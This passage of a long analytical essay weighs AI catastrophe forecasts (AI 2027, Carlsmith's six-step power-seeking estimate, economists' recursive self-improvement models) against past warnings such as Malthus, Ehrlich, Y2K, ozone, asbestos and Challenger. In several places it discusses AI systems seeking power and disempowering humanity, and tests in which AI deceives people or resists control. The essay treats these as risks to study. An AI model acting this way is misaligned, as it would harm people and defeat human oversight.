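If AI research soon hits a hard limit, *AI 2027* will be wrong for a reason familiar to the MIT team, whose own model showed growth running into limits. Recht points out that both warnings talk of exponentials, but growth is exponential only in the early part of each curve, and a critic has to ask what happens later.

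In the new model, AI progress can also slow down. Once AI has automated all of AI research, the pace depends largely on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. With Lifland's median settings, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of simulations, the doublings sped up instead. Because defensible settings give both results, the model is a poor guide to which will happen, but it represents the uncertainty better than a model in which progress can only speed up.

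### Reality at two-thirds speed

The charge of false precision partly fits *AI 2027*. It gives events a month, and sometimes a number, while the MIT team removed the scales from their graphs. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said this was a deliberate trade-off, because a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people something specific to examine. The dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when he began writing, but his median had moved later by publication. Lifland's own forecast with the new model had a median of mid-2032 and a one-in-ten chance of a date after 2085. Few readers would guess from a month-by-month story that his forecast was so uncertain.

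The detail did make the story easy to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities it could measure had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The group later said "more like 75%". The story has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 23 months become about 35, which moves the date to early 2028. At 75 per cent, it moves to late 2027. So the forecast was too fast, but by much less than one would expect from pure fantasy.

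This is weak evidence for the rest of the story, for the same reason that the standard run's good fit up to 2000 was weak evidence of collapse. The dramatic part of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, and *AI 2027* predicted only a small speedup in 2025. The speedup is also the part the team knows least about. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had overestimated the speedup for early 2025, because METR hadn't yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It thought that by the end of the year the speedup had reached about the level it had originally assumed for the beginning.

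These measures test forecasts of AI's capabilities, so even a perfect record on them would not show that AI will kill people. An accelerationist could accept every date in *AI 2027* and still expect the outcome to be good.

### Six guesses multiplied together

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the danger itself in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided one route to disaster by 2070 into six steps, gave each a probability assuming that the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. The last two columns of the table show each of his figures shifted by ten percentage points, capped at 100.

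| Step | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats them at important tasks | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting versions that do | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
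| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |

A ten-point disagreement is small for a guess of this kind, but it changes the answer by a factor of nearly eight. Carlsmith raised his own total to more than 10 per cent about a year later. The people Open Philanthropy asked to review the report gave totals ranging from less than 0.001 per cent to more than 75 per cent.

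Carlsmith had less data than the MIT team, who at least had figures for population and industry. There are no past superintelligences from which to estimate the fifth step. But he presented his numbers as personal judgements, and readers can substitute their own. The decimal in 5.1 comes from multiplying those numbers and is not a sign of precision. Readers can also more easily see how much the result depends on each guess than they could with World3, where a critic had to rerun about 150 equations to find out which guesses mattered.

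People who think the risk is higher have two main objections. One is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give a small number, because few people give any single step a probability near 100 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. It is most serious when the steps have a common cause. Suppose there is an even chance that controlling AI is hard, and that three of the steps each have a probability of 80 per cent if it is hard and 20 per cent if it is easy. Each step then has an overall probability of 50 per cent, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. The right answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26 per cent. Carlsmith tried to avoid this by making each probability depend on the earlier steps, but it's difficult to imagine that five unlikely things have happened and then judge the sixth afresh.

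The other objection is that he considered only one route to catastrophe. People could also use AI to start a war or make a plague, or they could give up control so gradually that no system ever has to seize it. These routes would add to the total risk, as would any catastrophe after 2070.

Sceptics can argue instead that the estimate is too high. A list of steps leading to disaster makes the disaster easier to imagine, and a reader who has just accepted four of them may overestimate the probability of the fifth. The list also has no separate step for how people would respond to a trillion dollars of damage. They might shut the systems down, as the economists expected people to clean up a filthy river. Carlsmith counted such responses within his fifth probability, but a reader who forgets them will put it too high. These objections show that 5 per cent summarises Carlsmith's opinions, which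 may still be well considered. They don't show that the risk is near zero or near certain.

### Economists join in

Some economists now model AI progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when better AI would speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating, even if companies added no more researchers or chips. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. The nine economists argue that an explosion needn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, firms have needed ever more research just to keep progress steady.

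Their condition is that three numbers, multiplied together, exceed one:

*return to research × research gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1*

They estimate the first by comparing two growth rates. Algorithms, the methods for training AI, have become about three times as efficient each year, and research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They put the last number at 6.5, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests to measure capability. The middle number must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

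For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which engineers at Anthropic said that AI made them four times as productive. The benefit had been near zero in early 2025, and Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so the three numbers multiply to roughly 0.6. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, "though they appear to be strengthening".

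That conclusion is also sensitive to its inputs. Another estimate they cite is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold, and in METR's own survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Putting these figures into the same formula gives four answers.

| | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles productivity | 0.3 | 0.6 |
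| AI quadruples productivity | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Only the last passes the threshold, and there are reasons to doubt it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and if algorithms have improved tenfold a year, research effort may have grown faster as well. Still, the conclusion isn't settled, because one published estimate can change it. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

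Unlike the old *AI 2027* model, their model includes several things that could slow AI progress. Suppose training an AI takes two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them need a thousand times less. The total needed still falls by only about half, because the other process hasn't changed. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until AI could improve the second process too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps to pick apples, because many researchers report that the agents have so far found only the easy improvements, like the apples on the lowest branches. AI might also get much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without becoming equally good at messier work. Shortages of chips, power or money could also slow progress, as could voters. Local opposition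 helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. The calculation leaves out the money that better AI earns, which pays for more chips and so for better AI. It also uses an average over a period when the effect was growing. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

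Nordhaus's complaint about measurement without data applies to the middle number, for which the economists say they have "almost no evidence". But they make this lack of evidence central to their paper and list figures that AI companies could publish to remedy it. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, and compare how much research they finish. The MIT team could not run a similar experiment to find out what a hundred times as much pollution would do to the world.

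An acceleration would not itself be a catastrophe, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that it could lead to one because sudden gains in capability would leave people less time to build safeguards. How dangerous that would be depends on how hard the safeguards are to build, which their equations don't include.

### The argument without a model

Yudkowsky and Soares don't fit a curve in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If every fault that titotal found were real, that would weaken one reason to expect superintelligence soon, but it wouldn't affect their argument about AI systems' unknown goals. Even the *AI 2027* forecast seems to have depended less on its model than the graphs suggested. One reader who defended the forecast in the discussion of titotal's post described the model as a check that the team's views didn't contradict known trends, not as the source of those views.

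*The Limits to Growth*, by contrast, relied on World3 to argue that growth and delay would probably lead to collapse before 2100. Faults in World3 therefore weakened its argument more than faults in the timelines model weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

Arguments made in words can also rest on weak assumptions, which are often harder to find. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about how technology has changed in the past and will change in future, rather than about technical facts. They mention that Geoffrey Hinton attributed his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed". Because the *AI 2027* team had published its code, titotal could show that a 10 per cent setting drove the forecast. Nobody can do the same with the claim that a superintelligence would probably have the wrong goals. Researchers have to test it indirectly,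 by training systems and looking for unintended goals, and then judge whether the results would hold for a far more capable system.

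## Why did the dangers named by Malthus, Ehrlich and the Y2K engineers not arrive?

A predicted disaster can fail to arrive because the danger was never real, because people heeded the warning and removed the danger, or because the forecaster got the date wrong. Sceptics who list Malthus, Ehrlich and Y2K beside AI usually assume the danger was never real. That assumption is right about Ehrlich's famines and Malthus's view of the future, only partly right about Y2K, and wrong about the ozone layer, which sceptics seldom list.

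| Warning | Verdict | Why the disaster didn't come |
|---|---|---|
| Malthus: population will always press against the food supply | Fair account of the past, false alarm about the future | Output outgrew population, and then families got smaller |
| Ehrlich: hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | False alarm | Farmers were already planting better seed, and he had overestimated the danger |
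| Y2K: computers will fail in January 2000 | Self-defeating for many large systems, false alarm about a general breakdown | Engineers repaired the worst programs, and most other failures were minor |
| Ozone: industrial gases will destroy the ozone layer | Self-defeating | Governments banned the gases |

### Malthus and the trap

Malthus supposed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while farmers can at best add an amount of food equal to the starting supply in each period. If both start at 1, then after two centuries the population would be 256 and the food supply 9. Since people can't live without food, something has to hold the population back. Malthus called hunger, disease and war "positive" checks because they raise the death rate. The main "preventive" check was late marriage, which lowers the birth rate.

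In Malthus's theory, people marry earlier in good times and more of their children survive. More labourers then work the same land, each produces less, and wages fall until the population stops growing. Better farming therefore increases the population in the long run without making people richer.

Malthus's theory describes much of the world before 1800 fairly well. Wages rose in Europe after the Black Death killed much of the workforce. In 2011 the economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor compared countries over the first fifteen centuries AD and found that places with better land or an earlier start in farming had denser populations, but not noticeably higher incomes. The income finding is weaker, because historians' income figures for 1500 are rough reconstructions.

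In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, the historian Bret Devereaux accepts that Malthus's conclusion follows if his premises hold for long enough, but argues that farming populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before they reached the Malthusian limit. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, without ever settling at a limit. Devereaux also doubts that the Black Death would have killed many fewer people if Europe's population had been 10 or 15 per cent smaller. Two societies with the same 3,000 calories a day can live very differently if only one of them has sound roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct.

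When Malthus wrote in 1798, Britain was entering the demographic transition, in which death rates fall before birth rates do and the population grows rapidly in between. He mistook this temporary growth for the normal state of things. Food production then grew too, which National Geographic attributes to the industrial revolution and the ploughing up of common land. As people became richer and better educated, they also had fewer children. This last change undermined his theory most, because in his model people who are better off have more children.

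People did not avert this danger by heeding Malthus, who disapproved of contraception. The explanation that he only got the date wrong doesn't fit well either, because the United Nations expects world population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080, and Devereaux thinks farmers can already grow enough food for that many. Malthus's theory had fitted centuries of history and failed just as he published it, which is a reason to distrust any forecast, hopeful or gloomy, that rests only on a long trend.

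### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, wrote that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people during the 1970s, "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". When he revised the book in 1971, he extended the predicted period of famine to the end of the 1980s.

Ehrlich had some reason for alarm. By his account, the world gained 70 million people in 1966 without producing any more food, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* calls his warnings overstated but plausible at the time, and notes that some older scientists shared his fears.

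Most of the figures for what happened instead come from Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*:

| | Around 1968 | Recently |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.5 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Deaths per 1,000 people each year | 12 | 8 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 57 years | 73 years |
| Share of people undernourished | 37% (developing countries) | 7.8% (world) |

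The two figures for hunger aren't quite comparable. According to Our World in Data, the series going back to 1970 covers only developing countries, and the UN's food agency has since changed its method and stopped updating it. WHO's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026) estimates that about 645 million people were hungry in 2025. If all of them lived in developing countries, which have nearly 7 billion people, the share there would be between 9 and 10 per cent, still about a quarter of the old figure.

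Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed a few million people in the 1970s, not hundreds of millions. According to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*, famines often killed more than 10 million people a decade until the 1960s and now kill one to two million. But the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* found that great famines, which kill more than 100,000 people, have kept breaking out since 1870.

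Ehrlich never accepted that he had been wrong. In 2006 he told the American broadcaster VOA that the world had suffered "a dispersed famine". He said 10 to 15 million people a year were dying for lack of an adequate diet, which added up to hundreds of millions since 1968. But his book had quoted an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were starving to death each year when he wrote it. By those numbers, starvation hadn't increased, although the population had nearly doubled. He had also forecast a large increase in the death rate, which instead fell by a third.

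Ehrlich claimed some credit, telling VOA that measures introduced after he and others raised the alarm had reduced the number of famines. The measure usually cited is the Green Revolution, in which farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted new varieties of wheat and rice that produced far more grain. If he were right, *The Population Bomb* would be a self-defeating warning, one that helped prevent what it predicted. But he had written that no crash programme could prevent the famines, so his forecast would be wrong even if one did.

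The Green Revolution was under way before Ehrlich's book came out in May 1968. The agronomist Norman Borlaug had been breeding wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and India imported thousands of tons of his seed in 1966. An American official coined the phrase "Green Revolution" in March 1968. Reason describes Borlaug's work as the kind of crash programme that Ehrlich had dismissed, and Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) argues that Ehrlich's warning was out of date when he made it.

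Ehrlich's best defence is that he expected the new seeds to buy time. In the revised edition he wrote that they would provide "only a decade or two" at best, and that food programmes without population control would be a "stay of execution". Borlaug partly agreed. Accepting the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he called the Green Revolution a breathing space of about three decades and urged people to curb population growth. More than five decades later, the world produces more food per person than it did in 1970.

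People who warned of famine in the 1940s and 1950s have a better claim to credit, because fear of hunger helped persuade American foundations to pay for plant breeding. In *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution* (2003), the economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated that without the new varieties, people in developing countries would have been eating 13 to 14 per cent fewer calories by 2000, and many more children would have been malnourished. That would have meant a great deal of suffering, but much less than Ehrlich predicted. His forecast would probably have failed even without Borlaug's work, partly because farmers would have ploughed more land and countries would have traded more food.

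### Was Ehrlich only early?

Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) announced his death on 13 March 2026, at the age of 93. The *New York Times* obituary said that he had faced criticism when his predictions "proved premature". Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) asked which of them had been premature. The question is fair, because a forecast is premature only if the event is still coming. WHO reported that hunger fell in 2025 for the third year running. It warned that conflict in the Middle East could leave 510 to 520 million people hungry in 2030, up from its earlier projection of 503 million, but even that would be a large improvement.

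In November the journal of the American National Academy of Sciences published a tribute that put Ehrlich's "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that the predictions had simply failed, though she admired how rarely he hedged them.

Some of the critics are careless too. RealClearMarkets says Ehrlich predicted that American life expectancy would fall to 42 by 1980 and that all important animal life in the sea would die out. Both claims come from "Eco-Catastrophe!", a 1969 magazine piece written as an imagined history of the following decade. The magazine presented it as what would happen if people carried on as they were, so critics have turned a scenario into a prediction, as they did with *The Limits to Growth*. Calling Ehrlich "wrong about everything" also goes too far, since most of the environmental trends on which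 he offered to bet Julian Simon in 1995 went his way. Noahpinion's *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong* argues that people should still listen to warnings about the environment.

The geographer Danny Dorling gives a different diagnosis. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, criticises a formula that Ehrlich published with John Holdren in 1971:

*I = P × A × T*

Here *I* is environmental damage, *P* is population, *A* is consumption per person and *T* is a correction for technology. Since *A* is total consumption divided by population, Dorling cancels the two *P*s and concludes that damage doesn't depend on the number of people. The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because total consumption still depends on the number of people. Ehrlich was wrong about famine mainly because he underestimated how much *T* would improve, and the economists made a similar criticism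 of World3.

### The millennium bug

The Y2K problem arose because programmers stored years as two digits to save computer memory, which was expensive in the 1960s and 1970s. Subtracting one such year from another gives the wrong answer when one is before 2000 and the other is not. In 1999 a program would work out the age of someone born in 1950 as 99 − 50, or 49. In 2000 it would get 00 − 50, or −50, and might then print nonsense, refuse a pension or stop. Some systems failed early because they dealt with future dates. In the mid-1990s the tills at a grocery in Warren, Michigan, kept crashing when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000, and the owners sued the supplier.

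To repair a program, engineers had to find every date in it, then either lengthen the year to four digits or use a cheaper method called windowing. A windowed program might, for example, read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The research firm IDC put the total cost at about $308 billion worldwide, nearly half of it in the United States.

Little went wrong on the night the year 2000 began. The American government lost the data from some of its spy satellites for several hours, and monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear plant without endangering anyone. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film wrongly recorded as a hundred years overdue. The most serious failure was discovered months later in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.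 It gave 154 women wrong results, and four women it had classed as low-risk had babies with the condition.

The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money spent preparing for Y2K had been wasted. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less than the English-speaking countries and fared about as well. Quiggin thought most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. In the United States, an estimated 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing to prepare, yet on the first working day of 2000 the Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number. Only 28 per cent of American schools had their most important systems ready by September 1999, and schools had little trouble either.

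John Koskinen, who directed the American government's preparations, replied that most other countries depended less on computers, and especially on old programs written for a single organisation. Countries that started late could also copy repairs others had worked out. Software companies had corrected the products they sold worldwide, so a firm in Milan benefited from work paid for in California. This weakens Quiggin's comparison but doesn't refute it, because Italy was a rich country with old programs of its own, although its banks had recently overhauled many of theirs for the launch of the euro.

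When the Y2K engineers set computers' clocks forward, programs failed, and after the repair they worked. This is the engineers' best evidence, because it is close to a controlled experiment on the system at risk. It proves that the fault was real, but not that every fault was worth repairing in advance.

Y2K was therefore a self-defeating warning for large banks, payrolls and benefit offices. A bank that has to repair thousands of interlocking programs after they all fail at once may be unable to pay anybody for weeks. The popular fear of power cuts and falling aircraft looks much more like a false alarm, because the power stayed on even in countries that had prepared very little. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the $308 billion was spent on each danger.

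### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

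*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later, research flights showed that ozone was depleted where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was abundant. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and soon tightened it into an almost complete ban on CFCs. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and has fallen since. A 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

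Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and his colleagues simulated a world without the treaty in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). In their model, the world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. The ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer by 2060.

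They assumed that production of the gases would have grown by 3 per cent a year, which multiplies it tenfold in 78 years. Economists attacked this kind of assumption in World3, and the same objection applies here, since companies might have given up CFCs anyway once they heard about the hole over Antarctica. Even then, the scientists' warning would have prevented the damage, but without a treaty. The argument also doesn't depend on the 3 per cent figure, because scientists had measured the damage before anyone banned the gases, and they knew what was causing it.

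The ozone layer, like the climate, has no market price, so Simon's mechanism would not have been enough on its own to protect it. Chemical companies did find substitutes for the chemicals that damaged it, as he would have expected, but mostly after governments gave them a reason to look.

### How to tell an averted disaster from an imaginary one

Anyone who credits a warning with preventing a disaster may be making the same mistake as a village that bangs drums at every eclipse and believes the drumming brings back the Sun. The claim is tempting because it turns every failed prediction into a success.

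Bayes' rule shows how much a quiet outcome should count against a warning. If the danger was imaginary, the disaster was certain not to happen. If it was real, then leaving luck aside, the disaster failed to happen only because people prevented it. So when nothing happens, one should multiply the odds that the danger was real by the chance that people would have prevented it. Suppose someone began with even odds:

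| Chance that people would have prevented a real disaster | Chance that the danger was real, once nothing has happened |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% |

Ehrlich's claim that no programme could stop the famines puts him close to the first row. Even in the last row, the estimate ends slightly below where it started. A quiet outcome never supports a warning by itself, so people who say "we averted it" need other evidence, such as the ozone measurements or the tests with the clocks set forward. Places where nobody acted can also provide evidence, but only if they didn't benefit from other people's work. The firm in Milan did benefit, and no single country can serve as a comparison for ozone because all countries share the same ozone layer.

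If AI companies add safeguards and no catastrophe follows, people who warned of one will credit the safeguards, and sceptics will say there was never any danger. The absence of a catastrophe won't settle that argument. Records of what the systems did in tests before the companies added safeguards would help much more, as such records did with Y2K.

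## How often are warnings right, and what does a false alarm cost?

Nobody knows how often warnings of disaster come true, because nobody has a complete list of them. Among the warnings researchers have found and counted, the share that came true ranges from none to more than half, depending on the study. The rate alone also doesn't determine whether to act on a warning. Acting on one that is probably false can be sensible if it requires little sacrifice and the danger is great, but governments have also done terrible things because they believed a false warning.

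### Three counts

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of cases in which authorities had ignored early warnings of harm. The editors also asked companies for examples of needless precaution, but received none they could use. For the second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), two researchers looked for such examples themselves.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of books critical of regulation. To accept a case, they required that a government had acted against a suspected danger, and that later evidence gave "high confidence" that the danger didn't exist. Only four passed. Their list of all 88 gives these totals:

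| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists still don't know | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu in 1976, a maize disease in 1971, and food irradiation, which American regulators were slow to allow.

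Four in 88 is not a reliable rate of false warnings, because the count omits some false claims and includes undecided cases. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led British parents to leave children unvaccinated, but Hansen and Tickner excluded it because no government had restricted the vaccine. The four false alarms make up 13 per cent of the settled cases. Counting the eleven cases on which no government acted as false alarms raises this to 35 per cent, and also treating every undecided case as false raises it to 63 per cent. Some undecided cases have since come to look more like false alarms. For example, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization in 2024 found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

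The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the verdicts of "real" as well, when the study first appeared as a journal article. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox 2007) says the study treated uncertain statistical associations as proven causes and cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements. Cox argued that even a danger that didn't exist could pass as real by such standards. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

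Their study is stronger evidence against the critics' lists than against the idea that false alarms are common. All 88 cases came from people who thought the alarm was false, so we would expect many false alarms among them. Yet they include correct warnings about acid rain, the ozone layer, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. This is a reason to check a ready-made list of failed warnings before relying on it.

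Two forecasting researchers who reject the usual view of global warming reached the opposite result. They asked experts for past alarms similar to the one about the climate and kept 26 of the 71 suggestions. An alarm had to forecast human catastrophe from people's effects on the environment, have the support of experts, politicians and the media, and come with calls for strong action. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011), an unpublished manuscript, reports that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, and that governments acted on 23 of them and did harm in 20. *Forecasting global climate change* (Green and Armstrong, 2014) adds that government action did no good in any of the cases.

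The statistician Andrew Gelman knew two of the 26 cases well and disagreed with how the researchers had coded them. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, pointed out that they had coded the radon warning as wrong in direction, which would mean that breathing radon prevents lung cancer. Hansen and Tickner list the same warning as real. The 26 cases include the famine warnings of Malthus, Ehrlich and the MIT team, but also warnings about asbestos and lead in petrol, which nobody should call false alarms. The list was meant to support Green and Armstrong's forecast of no warming trend, but the ten warmest years on record were 2015 to 2024.

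For a third count, the sociologist Allan Mazur tried to avoid hand-picking cases by using an earlier researcher's collection of 31 public controversies over technology and health between 1948 and 1971. Looking back a generation later, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He also looked for signs that people could have used at the time to tell them apart. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group, and when they didn't appear alongside many other health scares. Whether somebody had hyped the warning made no difference.

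| Count | Warnings | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur | 31 controversies over technology and health | 18 | 13 | 0 |
| Green and Armstrong | 26 environmental alarms | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Hansen and Tickner | 88 alarms that critics had called false | 28 | 4 | 56 |

Mazur's count is the most useful of the three, because whoever chose the cases didn't yet know how they would end. But the sample is small, and every case in it had already become a controversy. His finding about hype weakens the case of critics who dismiss the AI warning because companies profit from the publicity. His other two signs give a mixed result for AI. Some of the people warning are leading scientists, but they mostly warn in books and open letters, at a time when there are many other alarms. Few of the warnings in the three counts concerned anything larger than a disease or a polluted region, so the counts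 can't show how often warnings that civilisation will collapse or that everyone will die are right.

### Asbestos

Some true warnings took a century to have their full effect. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who had died with scarred lungs. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten who had worked in the same room. But Murray added that the disease had become less likely because factories now took more care to keep dust out of workers' lungs.

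Nellie Kershaw, who spun asbestos in Rochdale, became too ill to work in 1922. Her employer, Turner Brothers, refused to compensate her and denied that asbestos was poisonous. She died in 1924, aged 33. In 1930, two government researchers reported that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs. Parliament then required factories to control dust, but the rules left out most of the builders, shipyard workers and insulation fitters who used the finished product.

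In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at the Rochdale factory had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and the company tried to stop him publishing. Researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Because mesothelioma usually takes decades to develop, it was still killing about 2,500 people a year in Britain in the 2010s.

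### Leaded petrol

Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol made car engines run smoothly, and the leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five men who made tetraethyl lead at a refinery in New Jersey died after suffering delirium and convulsions. Thomas Midgley, who had led the discovery, had himself taken several weeks off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. After the deaths, he told reporters that ordinary drivers were in no danger and washed his hands in the compound to prove it.

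Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that poisoning from leaded petrol would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. The government appointed a committee, which compared drivers and garage workers over a few months and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good reason for a ban. But it said longer experience might reveal harm, and asked the government to keep studying the question. Instead, for the next forty years, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry.

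In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues found that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. As the United States phased out leaded petrol, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990. By one estimate from 2022, Americans then alive had lost an average of 2.6 IQ points each to lead. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

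### Challenger

A warning can also come true suddenly. Rubber rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After a cold launch in January 1985, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, found that hot gas had leaked past some of the rings. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, wrote that July that if the company didn't solve the problem, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

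On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning's launch of *Challenger* was below freezing. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 12°C, the temperature of the joints at the coldest earlier launch. NASA officials objected strongly. A senior Thiokol manager then told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, and all seven astronauts died.

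The engineers were right, but they had made their case badly. They discussed the flights with damaged rings, and because one of those flights took place on a warm day, temperature didn't seem to matter much. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage. There had been three cases of damage on the twenty launches at about 19°C or more, while all four colder launches had damaged rings. NASA's managers needed to count the flights on which nothing went wrong to see how strong the warning was. Lists of famous warnings also leave out the cases in which nothing went wrong.

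Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

In all three cases, the people who gave the warning could already point to physical damage, such as scarred lungs, dead refinery workers or scorched rubber. They also claimed no more than what eventually happened. Lucy Deane, for example, didn't predict that asbestos would kill thousands of people a year. Ehrlich, by contrast, predicted far more than the hunger he had seen. The AI warning could still be true, but these cases suggest asking what comparable evidence there is for it. The obvious candidates are tests in which AI systems deceive people or resist control, though sceptics can reasonably ask how much we can learn from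 them about a far more capable system.

### Lists of ignored prophets

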